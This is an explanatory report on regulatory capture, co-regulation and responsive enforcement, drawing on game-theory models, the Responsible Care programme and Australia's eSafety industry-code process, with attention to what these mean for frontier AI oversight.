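# Industry-drafted codes, staff movement and regulatory capture in AI oversight

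## Co-regulation, regulatory capture and frontier AI oversight

Online safety regulators are public bodies that supervise how companies such as those running social media services, search engines and app stores handle illegal and harmful material. They work closely with the companies they supervise. In Australia, industry associations draft rules and the regulator decides whether to approve them. Staff move between regulators and the companies' trust and safety teams, which write and apply the companies' own rules on harmful content and conduct. Officials and company staff meet regularly, both in formal proceedings and outside them.

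Governments are now building public supervision of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risks at issue are severe and include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the models themselves. Would working relationships like those in online safety help this oversight or weaken it? Regulators have a reason to stay close to developers, who hold much of the information they need. But a regulator that takes its rules, recruits and facts from an industry may end up taking the industry's side, which is usually called regulatory capture. People use that term loosely, and answering the question requires a stricter definition.

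### Who drafts, who approves and who enforces

Forms of regulation differ in how much of the work the state does. The Australian Law Reform Commission's (ALRC) *Regulatory forms* puts them on a continuum from self-regulation to direct government regulation. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) has a very similar scale for British communications markets. The examples below come from the ALRC's account of Australian media rules.

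| Form | Who drafts | Who approves | Who enforces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Industry | Industry | Industry | The advertisers' code of ethics |
| Co-regulation | Industry | Regulator | Regulator, often after industry has handled complaints first | Codes for commercial television and radio |
| Direct regulation | Parliament, government or regulator | Parliament, government or regulator | Public authorities | Classification of films and computer games |

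Under co-regulation, industry writes or runs rules that the state approves and can enforce. The rules usually take the form of an industry code, which companies or their associations draft and submit to a regulator for approval. If the draft is not good enough, the regulator can impose a fallback rule itself. Ofcom argued in 2008 that industry-led schemes can be quick and flexible and often cost society less than formal regulation, but that they work best where companies' incentives match the public's. A credible fallback rule is one way to bring those incentives closer, and economists have modelled the bargaining that results.

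The boundaries between these forms are blurred. The ALRC places quasi-regulation, where government influences companies to act without making a formal rule, between self-regulation and co-regulation. For example, three Australian internet providers agreed to filter a list of child abuse addresses while the government was proposing to make filtering compulsory. AI developers' voluntary safety commitments to governments belong at about the same point. Lee and Wilding (2020) examined 11 self-regulatory and eight co-regulatory schemes and found that the self-regulatory ones did better at engaging consumers and citizens in rule-making, so a bigger role for the state does not automatically increase public participation.

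Three regulators matter most here. eSafety, the office of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, must by law ask industry to draft codes first, and the Commissioner may register a code only if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If a draft falls short, eSafety can make its own rule instead, called an industry standard. It enforces both codes and standards. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and drafts the Act's codes of practice itself after consultation, so the British system is closer to direct regulation than the Australian one. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It organised the writing of a code of practice, led by independent experts, that developers can sign to show how they comply.

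Australia is moving toward direct regulation. On 25 November 2026, its Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law that will require platforms to detect and reduce risks from harmful content, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

### What counts as capture

Most discussions of capture go back to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to compel people to obtain cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or price-fixing. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads.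 The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railroad hauls were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although readers now treat the two as inseparable.

Stigler's method was to see who gains from a rule and to infer its purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object, following the economist Roger Noll, that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. Their own definition is narrower. Capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through "the intent and action of the industry itself".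 Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few allegations of capture meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the best American candidate. Stigler reported that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that such a high standard may miss real cases, but defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are far more common.

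Even the public interest is hard to define in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, who named 14 goals for regulation. But preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and it is a reasonable standard for frontier oversight, which is narrowly concerned with severe risks. Online safety has a standard in the Australian test of appropriate community safeguards, though it is vague.

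Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state scrapped the regulation or entirely replaced the policy and the agency. Moss and Carpenter, later in the same volume, judge that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, finding some undue influence in a co-regulatory scheme is a reason to repair it, but not yet to abolish it.

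In Stigler's account, firms want regulation because it keeps rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Corrosive capture is the more relevant danger for safety rules. Public debate about AI has often focused on Stigler's version, in which large developers welcome licensing because small ones could not afford it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead about rules that are too weak, or about having no rules at all. In early 2024, most of those interviewed did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

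### Money, information and outlook

Material capture works through self-interest. An official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry, an agency may depend on the firms for funds, or firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency. Engstrom (2013) links this classic account to unequal stakes, in which the few who bear heavy costs find it easier to organise than the many who each benefit a little.

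Informational capture works through volume and complexity. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes the process in American rule-making, mainly for pollution and toxic substances. The agency must by law consider everything submitted to it, and no rule limits how much a company may send. Letters, technical memoranda, meetings and petitions pile up over the life of a rule. Public interest groups without the money or expertise to follow it all drop out, which leaves the agency with a lopsided record and threats of litigation from one side. Staff who believe in their agency's mission may then be relieved to let industry write the regulation, because it is the quickest way to a final rule. Co-regulation officially starts with industry drafting the rules.

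Wagner holds that all this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes such cases. They may serve the public just as badly, so they still count against a cooperative arrangement, but as a source of deference rather than as proven capture. Wagner also lists secrecy among the burdens that a company can impose on everyone else, and in frontier AI too little information is at least as likely to be a problem as too much.

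Cultural capture is regulatory capture in which officials come to share the industry's outlook without bribery or pressure. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, proposes that regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as part of their own group, people they see as higher in status, and people in their social circle. Much of the support comes from experiments outside regulation. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoons were assigned at random. In another, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz.

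Kwak relies more on anecdote for regulators. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new US consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator. The story is telling, but it doesn't show how common the attitude was or how it affected policy. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes this again, because regulatory decisions have too many causes at once and data on officials' social ties are hard to find.

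Softer forms of industry influence seem to matter most in AI policy. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews) and advocacy (13), followed by influence over academics (10), control over what information reaches policymakers (9) and the industry's status (7). These are perceptions from a small sample, and the researchers deliberately excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

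### Signs of deference

A regulator's motives are hard to observe, so it makes sense to look first at what it does. Deference is a regulator's habit of accepting a company's account or terms when the evidence would justify checking or acting. Four signs of deference tend to show up in public records, and Kwak's account of American bank regulation before the financial crisis that began in 2007 has cases that fit each one.

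- The regulator sets weaker rules than comparable regulators do. In the 1990s the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, classed credit card late fees as interest. Citibank, whose card business sat in South Dakota, could then disregard California's limits on such fees.
- It makes concessions that it does not explain. In 2003 the same office proposed to override more state law and received over 2,700 comment letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The office kept the core of it, and Congress's auditors later reported that it could have documented the process better.
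- It leaves breaches without action. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, so that IndyMac looked sounder than it was and avoided further restrictions.
- It relies on company assurances. The Securities and Exchange Commission let major investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, and barely used the oversight powers it gained in exchange.

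Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A regulator may work under a narrower statute than another, have too few staff to pursue every breach, or have no source of facts except the company. Kwak allows that the Comptroller's office may simply have read the law that way on the late fees. The signs are stronger evidence when several occur together and consistently favour the industry. Even then, they show only that the regulator deferred to the industry, and establishing capture also requires tracing that deference to something the industry did.

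Friendly contact and shared careers are much weaker evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father, which would give the police good reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. They find the same gap in one of the most quoted documents in the literature, an 1892 letter from the lawyer Richard Olney to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one interested man expected the commission to do.

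Contact between regulators and companies also has legitimate uses. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. An official's diary would record a meeting the same way whether the regulator learned of a flaw and demanded a fix or agreed to let the matter drop, so what happened afterwards is better evidence.

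### What frontier oversight has to find out

A public supervisor of frontier AI needs to know what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network or guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen. It needs to know whether the safeguards hold against determined attempts to get around them, and whether the model behaves in use as it did in testing. It also needs some warning, before public release, of what a developer is training or already running internally.

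Outsiders can run limited tests on a released model. They cannot examine unreleased models, versions without safeguards, training methods, internal test results or incident records unless the developer gives them access or a law requires it to. Many of the people best able to interpret that material work for the few companies that hold it.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules require, that the largest companies will shape whatever rules emerge, and that courts applying general law on fraud, harm and contract will usually do better. The argument is stronger for AI's many everyday uses than for frontier risks. A handful of firms hold much of the critical knowledge about those risks, so a regulator with legal powers could in principle obtain it, and a damages claim after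 a biological attack comes too late to be much use. Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture also weakens the case for relying on courts, since an industry may itself have worked to prevent rules. However, the concentration of knowledge in a few firms also makes capture harder to detect, because a regulator that can check a developer's account only with that developer's help will find it hard to notice when it has begun to defer.

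## When cooperation with industry works and when it becomes capture

A regulator that needs a company's help to learn the facts has a reason to treat it gently, and the company can exploit that leniency. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly in pollution control, workplace safety and nursing homes. Their models explain when cooperation protects the public better than strict enforcement, and how it goes wrong.

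### What both sides can gain

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) starts from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule. The dispute delayed the firm's modernisation for several years, and the firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. By Scholz's rough figures, the first firm removed 100 tons of pollution a year for $2 million, and the second removed at most 75 tons a year for $3 million.

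Cooperation helps because it lets inspectors be flexible. A general rule fits the average plant, so an inspector who enforces every line of it may impose pointless costs in one factory and miss a worse hazard in another. Firms are also more willing to report a new problem if they expect help solving it. The agency spends less time inspecting cooperative firms and taking them to court, so it has more time for worse ones. These benefits matter most where the work is too complex for anyone to specify in advance exactly what a company must do.

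But both sides can cheat. A firm that the agency trusts can do less than it promised. In Scholz's illustration, it then spends only $1 million, and the agency unknowingly settles for removing 50 tons. The agency can let the firm pay for a new process and then demand the scrubber as well, which removes 125 tons and costs the firm $4 million. The cooperating parties in California worried about being cheated in these ways. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

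Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. If they met only once, cooperation would be unlikely.

### The repeated game

Regulators and firms usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that evades the rules risks losing the regulator's future cooperation. Scholz recommends a tit-for-tat strategy, in which the agency cooperates at first, enforces strictly against a firm that has evaded, and cooperates again once the firm complies. Whether a firm complies then depends on how much it values the future and how quickly the agency detects evasion.

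Suppose that in each period a firm earns T by evading while the regulator trusts it, R by complying, and P once relations have turned hostile, where T > R > P. The discount factor, d, is the value to the firm today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. The regulator takes k periods to detect evasion.

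A firm that always complies earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1−d) today. A firm that evades and keeps evading earns T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1−d^k) + P·d^k]/(1−d). Complying is at least as good when

R ≥ T(1−d^k) + P·d^k,

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The fraction is what the firm gains each period from evading, divided by how much its payoff falls once the regulator detects the evasion.

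Suppose, for illustration, that T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The fraction is then 2/4, or 0.5. If the regulator detects evasion after one period, any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.5 complies. If detection takes two periods, the threshold rises to about 0.71, and if it takes four, to about 0.84. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore comply if detection took one period but evade if it took two or more, even though the penalties are the same.

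Scholz makes the same point with a cost of capital of 20% a year, which he translates into a discount factor of 0.8. That is well above the threshold of 0.5 in his pollution example. If the agency needs two years to learn what a firm has done, the factor drops to 0.64. If we extend his arithmetic, it would be 0.51 after three years, just above the threshold, and 0.41 after four, which is below it.

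The formula assumes that the firm keeps evading and the regulator stays hostile. Tit for tat is more forgiving, so a firm could evade, comply through a round of strict enforcement, and then evade again. Scholz therefore adds a second condition to rule this out. If a firm that complies under strict enforcement earns 0 in the illustration above, it gains by repeating this cycle unless its discount factor is at least about 0.67, even if the regulator detects evasion after one period. The regulator could prevent this by never again trusting a firm that has cheated, but then a firm with a bad record would have no reason to reform.

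Cooperation is easier to sustain when detection is faster or compliance is cheaper. In a separate illustration, Scholz finds that letting cooperative firms use methods that cut their costs by 10% lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.23. The threshold rises when regulators ask for more than the legal minimum in return for leniency. Firms that are close to bankruptcy or expect the current rules to disappear have little reason to think about later rounds.

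### Sanctions that rise when persuasion fails

Scholz assumes that firms care only about costs. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) assume that motives are mixed but give much the same advice. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes. Many managers wanted to make money but also to obey the law or look after their residents. Inspectors who treated them as cheats from the start insulted them and made them less willing to act voluntarily. Some firms took advantage of inspectors who relied only on persuasion.

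A regulator often cannot tell in advance which motive will win, so Ayres and Braithwaite want it to try persuasion first and get tougher step by step if that fails. They draw the steps as a pyramid, because most of the work should happen at the bottom:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. civil penalties
4. criminal prosecution
5. suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

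The severe penalties at the top of the pyramid give firms a reason to cooperate when the regulator tries persuasion at the bottom. Intermediate penalties matter just as much. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a modest breach, because the public and politicians would not accept it. Rising penalties also discourage a firm from holding out for a more lenient settlement.

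The book has a second pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite place what they call enforced self-regulation in between, where firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them. This is close to co-regulation, except that each firm writes rules for itself. On this view, an industry keeps the privilege of drafting rules only while the results are good, so the state has to be ready to withdraw it.

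Ayres and Braithwaite cite a later study by Scholz of 34 American states, in which workplace safety enforcement prevented more injuries where it was generally cooperative but firm with the "bad apples". They also draw on a survey of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group of agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but admit that the data could not show whether they were effective. Records of an unused power don't reveal whether firms fear it or have learned that the regulator will never use it. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) adds that soft measures work only if the regulator is able and willing to escalate to its most severe sanctions.

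Rechtschaffen (2000) favors keeping deterrence as the basis of American environmental enforcement while adding more help with compliance, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure. In practice the two positions overlap a good deal. They differ mainly over whether a regulator should have to justify punishing a firm or justify not punishing it.

### Approving a code as a take-it-or-leave-it offer

In the repeated game the rules are already fixed, but under co-regulation industry also writes them, which gives it a different kind of advantage. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how an official with the sole right to propose a budget can exploit voters who dislike the result of voting no. An industry association that submits a code for approval is in a similar position to that official.

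In a simple model, a single number measures how strict a rule is, and industry wants it low while the regulator wants it high. If the regulator rejects industry's draft, it can impose a fallback rule with a strictness of 80. Making that rule takes staff, time and perhaps a court case, and the regulator would accept a rule up to 15 points weaker to avoid this. It therefore accepts any draft with a strictness of at least 80 − 15 = 65, and an industry that knows this offers 65.

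The table varies the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Situation | Strictness of the regulator's own rule | Cost of getting it | Weakest draft the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Weaker fallback rule | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Cheaper fallback rule | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| More expensive fallback rule | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Regulator can amend clauses itself | 80 | 3 | 77 |

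A power to amend helps because the regulator can rewrite the weak clauses of a draft instead of having to accept the whole draft or start again. Amending is harder if only the companies know whether a stricter clause is technically feasible, and industry then regains much of its advantage. A legal minimum also helps. If a court would strike down the approval of any code below 70, industry has to offer 70, but a test as vague as "appropriate community safeguards" gives much less protection.

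The regulator in the starting case is honest and wants what the public wants, yet it approves a rule 15 points weaker than the one it would have written. A weak code alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. But industry may also deliberately make the fallback rule more expensive, for example by threatening lawsuits or flooding the agency with submissions of the kind Wagner described. In the table, raising the cost from 15 to 30 lowers the code from 65 to 50. Industry has then acted to weaken the rule, which is much closer to what Carpenter and Moss mean by corrosive capture.

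In this simple version the regulator never rejects a draft, because industry knows exactly what the regulator will accept, whereas real associations have to guess. Suppose they think the regulator's cost is equally likely to be 5 or 15. A draft of 75 is sure to pass. A draft of 65 passes half the time, and otherwise the regulator writes its own rule of 80, for an average of 72.5. An industry that cares only about the average will offer 65. Rejections can therefore be a normal part of a scheme that works. They may also improve later offers, since a regulator that writes its own rule shows that its cost is low.

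Scholz describes a similar bargain over enforcement. Firms that act together can offer a lower level of compliance in return for lenient treatment, and the agency gains by accepting if its only alternative is to fight all of them. He thinks this is most likely when an isolated agency regulates a single, well-organised industry that does not benefit as a whole from the regulation.

### How cooperation permits capture

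The survey of 96 Australian regulators also found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, dealt with one industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the repeated game predicts this pattern, because people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. Capture theory also predicts it, because repeated contact lets a company and an official build trust and lets each find out whether the other is open to a corrupt bargain. A supervisor of a handful of frontier AI developers would meet at least the first two conditions, few companies and a single industry, from the start.

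The usual protections against capture are rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion and spreading an agency's work over many industries. Each makes a cosy relationship harder to form, but also removes some of the familiarity and flexibility that make cooperation worthwhile.

Scholz shows how easily cooperation can become capture. In his pollution example, strict enforcement gains the agency 25 tons a year whatever the firm does. If the agency values the political support it gets from lenient enforcement as much as 26 tons, it will always be lenient, and the firm will do best by always evading. Scholz calls this combination the enforcement equivalent of capture.

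Ayres and Braithwaite instead model capture as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agency gives to the firm's payoff, with the rest going to the public's. The illustrative payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 can be used here for both sides, with 0 for a side that cooperates while the other cheats. An agency that gives the firm's payoff a weight of *a* gets 5*a* from tolerating evasion and 1 from fighting it, so it stops fighting once *a* is above 0.2. Officials who care almost four times as much about the public as about the firm may therefore never punish it.

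Some sympathy for the firm can also help, because an agency that cares about the burden it places on firms has less reason to harass a company that is complying. Both sides are better off when they move from mutual hostility to mutual cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though it is not regulatory capture as defined earlier, because policy does not move away from the public interest. With the same numbers, the agency stops harassing compliant firms only when the weight passes 0.4, and by then it is already too lenient with cheats. Other payoffs can reverse that order. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional norms can prevent the harassment without encouraging the leniency, because colleagues would disapprove of both.

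### Giving a third party access and standing

Norms are hard to rely on when the people who share them work closely with the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a structural remedy in an article of 1991, *Tripartism*, and developed it in their book. The law would bring a public interest group into the relationship as a third party with three powers:

- access to all the information the regulator has;
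- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative walks round with the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can take the case to court if the inspector fails to act on a serious breach. They wrote that most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws in this way, with minor variations.

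The third party makes capture more expensive. If any one group can enforce the law, a company that wants to evade it safely has to win over the agency and every group. Suppose, again for illustration, that evading the law safely is worth 2 to the company and that winning over each organisation costs 1. The company would gain if it had to capture only the agency, but capturing the agency and two groups would cost 3, which is more than the evasion is worth.

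Groups can be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that a group's position should be open to challenge. Members can vote out leaders who have sold out, and rival groups can compete to take over its role, provided all the groups have the same information as the regulator. They add that some campaigners are practically impossible to buy. This is persuasive where several competent groups exist. In a small technical field there may be only one or two, and if they depend on the same donor, or on the industry itself for jobs and research funds, a company may not have to win them over separately.

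Funding is the harder problem. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that legal rights alone are not enough, and that the scheme "will not work" if the weaker party has no power base and no information base. They want the state to pay for technical and legal help. Wagner's account of American rule-making suggests that full access without funding could simply give groups more documents than they have time to read.

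A group may also be too aggressive. If it sues whenever it can, companies lose their reason to cooperate. Scholz's study of 34 states provides some evidence for this, since enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may cause complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that groups shut out of negotiations have a strong reason to take the few chances for enforcement they get, while groups with a real say can wait for a better result.

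They intended their design for putting settled rules into practice, and they warn that one group would be too narrow a basis for taking part in writing the rules. Public participation in drafting an industry code would have to be broader, and it would need powers that the industry could not take back. A former member of the American chemical industry's Public Advisory Panel recalls in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the industry abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006. This is one participant's account, but it shows the weakness of a panel that the industry can abolish.

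### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The chemical industry also ran one of the best-known experiments in self-regulation, the Responsible Care programme. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry had such a reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

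Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes told companies what kinds of programme to run but not how far to reduce pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outside check was required. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association could expel a persistent offender but had not yet done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

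King and Lenox tested whether the programme had nevertheless made members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

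Larger and better-known companies were more likely to take part, as were companies that polluted more than others in their industry. Some of these polluters may have wanted to learn, but a company that pollutes more also has more to gain from a respectable label.

In the main analysis, members' emissions relative to the rest of their sector improved more slowly than non-members' did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility only with itself over time, but this method provides little information about companies that were members throughout. The data therefore provide no evidence that the programme sped up its members' progress, and they do not firmly establish that it slowed them down.

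Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make their later progress look slower. The study measured only toxic emissions, so it cannot rule out gains in areas such as accidents or worker safety.

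The repeated game shows why such a programme would struggle. If nobody outside can tell whether a company is following the code, k becomes very large and d^k falls towards zero. Even a company the association identified as lagging could expect an offer of help rather than a penalty. If discovery leaves a company no worse off than complying, P is at least as high as R, so (T−R)/(T−P) is 1 or more and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Only companies that already wanted to comply would do so.

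King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association that American nuclear plant operators run to police their own safety. According to the legal scholar Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees describes as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice it showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them, so although the comparison fits the theory, it cannot show how much of the institute's success came from the threat of the regulator.

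Responsible Care later replaced its old codes with a new management system and included third-party verification in a mandatory security programme, according to a reply to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear, impartial compliance checks.

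### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Responsible Care had no state approval and no fallback rule, so it shows only what happens without sanctions. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closer to testing how well co-regulation works with sanctions in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They followed a sample of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that had promised to police themselves improved their compliance.

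Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The repeated game predicts this, because close surveillance shortens the time to detection. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to change, were less likely to keep the promise.

Facilities were also more likely to follow through on a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is hard to explain with a theory based on penalties alone. A company that promises to reform only under pressure from a regulator may do no more than it must. The result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that companies have mixed motives and their advice to begin with persuasion, as long as the regulator keeps inspecting after the company has made its promise.

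## How Australian industry codes are drafted and approved

Australia's online safety scheme has state approval and a fallback rule, both of which Responsible Care lacked. The Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, divides the online industry into eight sections. Six are social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers, and the makers and sellers of equipment. The other two are broader groups. "Relevant electronic services" include messaging, email, dating and online games, while "designated internet services" cover most other websites and apps, including file storage and generative AI.

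eSafety has asked for codes in two rounds. The first dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. The second dealt with material that is mostly legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography.

### The procedure

The Act and eSafety's *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024) set out these steps:

1. eSafety publishes a position paper explaining what it expects from the codes.
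2. It sends a formal notice to associations that represent a section of the industry. The notice lists what the code must deal with and allows at least 120 days.
3. The associations write the drafts, in practice through a joint steering group, and consult eSafety along the way.
4. They publish the drafts and invite comments from companies and the public for at least 30 days. The comments go to the associations, which decide what to do with them.
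5. They submit the codes to eSafety, with their reasons and a record of the consultation.
6. The Commissioner decides whether each code provides "appropriate community safeguards" and whether the associations consulted properly.
7. If so, the Commissioner may register the code, which then binds every company in that section, including those outside the associations. If not, eSafety can write a fallback rule after its own public consultation.

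eSafety can generally step in only if the associations don't deliver, miss an interim target or submit something inadequate. If a registered code later turns out to be deficient, eSafety must wait until it has been on the register for 180 days, ask the association to repair it, and write a fallback rule only if that fails.

The law also makes refusing a code riskier for eSafety than approving one. The association that wrote a code can ask a tribunal to review a refusal, but the Act gives no matching right to parents or charities who think an approved code is too weak. Parliament can strike down a fallback rule but, as eSafety has pointed out, not an industry code. In the bargaining model, these differences help industry because they make the regulator less willing to write its own rule.

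### The first round

Parliament wanted every section of the industry to have a registered code within six months of the Act's start, or a fallback rule within 12 months, but no section met either target.

eSafety published its first position paper in September 2021. On 11 April 2022 it sent notices to six associations, including the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), which speaks for large online companies, and the Communications Alliance, which speaks for telecoms firms. It later moved their deadline from September to November. The associations consulted the public for 30 days in September, received 88 submissions and delivered eight drafts on 18 November 2022.

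On 9 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the industry drafters that none of the eight draft codes was likely to pass. Her letter on designated internet services, eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), goes through that draft measure by measure. One clause required companies to have systems for enforcing their rules on violent and criminal material, but did not clearly require them to use those systems. eSafety feared that a company could comply by publishing a policy without enforcing it. Ray (2023), in *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes*, reported that children's rights campaigners believed the drafts would have given Australian children less protection than they already had.

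The associations revised the drafts, held a second consultation that drew 25 submissions, and resubmitted all eight on 31 March. On 31 May the Commissioner accepted five codes, covering social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. eSafety registered them on 16 June 2023. The Commissioner deferred her decision on the search engine code and refused the other two. eSafety explained in June that the code for designated internet services still did not require file storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive to detect known child sexual abuse material. The code for relevant electronic services left out email and some partially encrypted messaging.

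eSafety then wrote its own rules for both sections. It consulted on drafts until 21 December 2023 and registered the final versions on 21 June 2024, about 17 months after Parliament's target date. It built them on industry's drafts and changed them in response to comments. For example, companies argued that an exception for measures that were not technically feasible was too narrow, while other respondents feared that a loose definition would let companies avoid measures they could perfectly well take. eSafety added further exceptions but also gave itself the power to demand a report justifying any exception that a company claimed.

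### What changed between draft and registered code

eSafety's pressure had its clearest effect on the deadline for compliance reports. In the November 2022 drafts, a company had six months to respond when eSafety asked for a report on how it was following the code. For designated internet services, eSafety calculated that it could wait 18 months after registration to see a report from many companies, because the code would start six months after registration and no report would fall due in the following 12 months. It suggested a two-month deadline instead. InnovationAus' *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes* reported that the March 2023 versions of all eight codes adopted this limit. In the repeated game described earlier, a shorter wait for information makes evasion less attractive.

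The deadline was one of several points on which eSafety objected, and industry did not yield on all of them.

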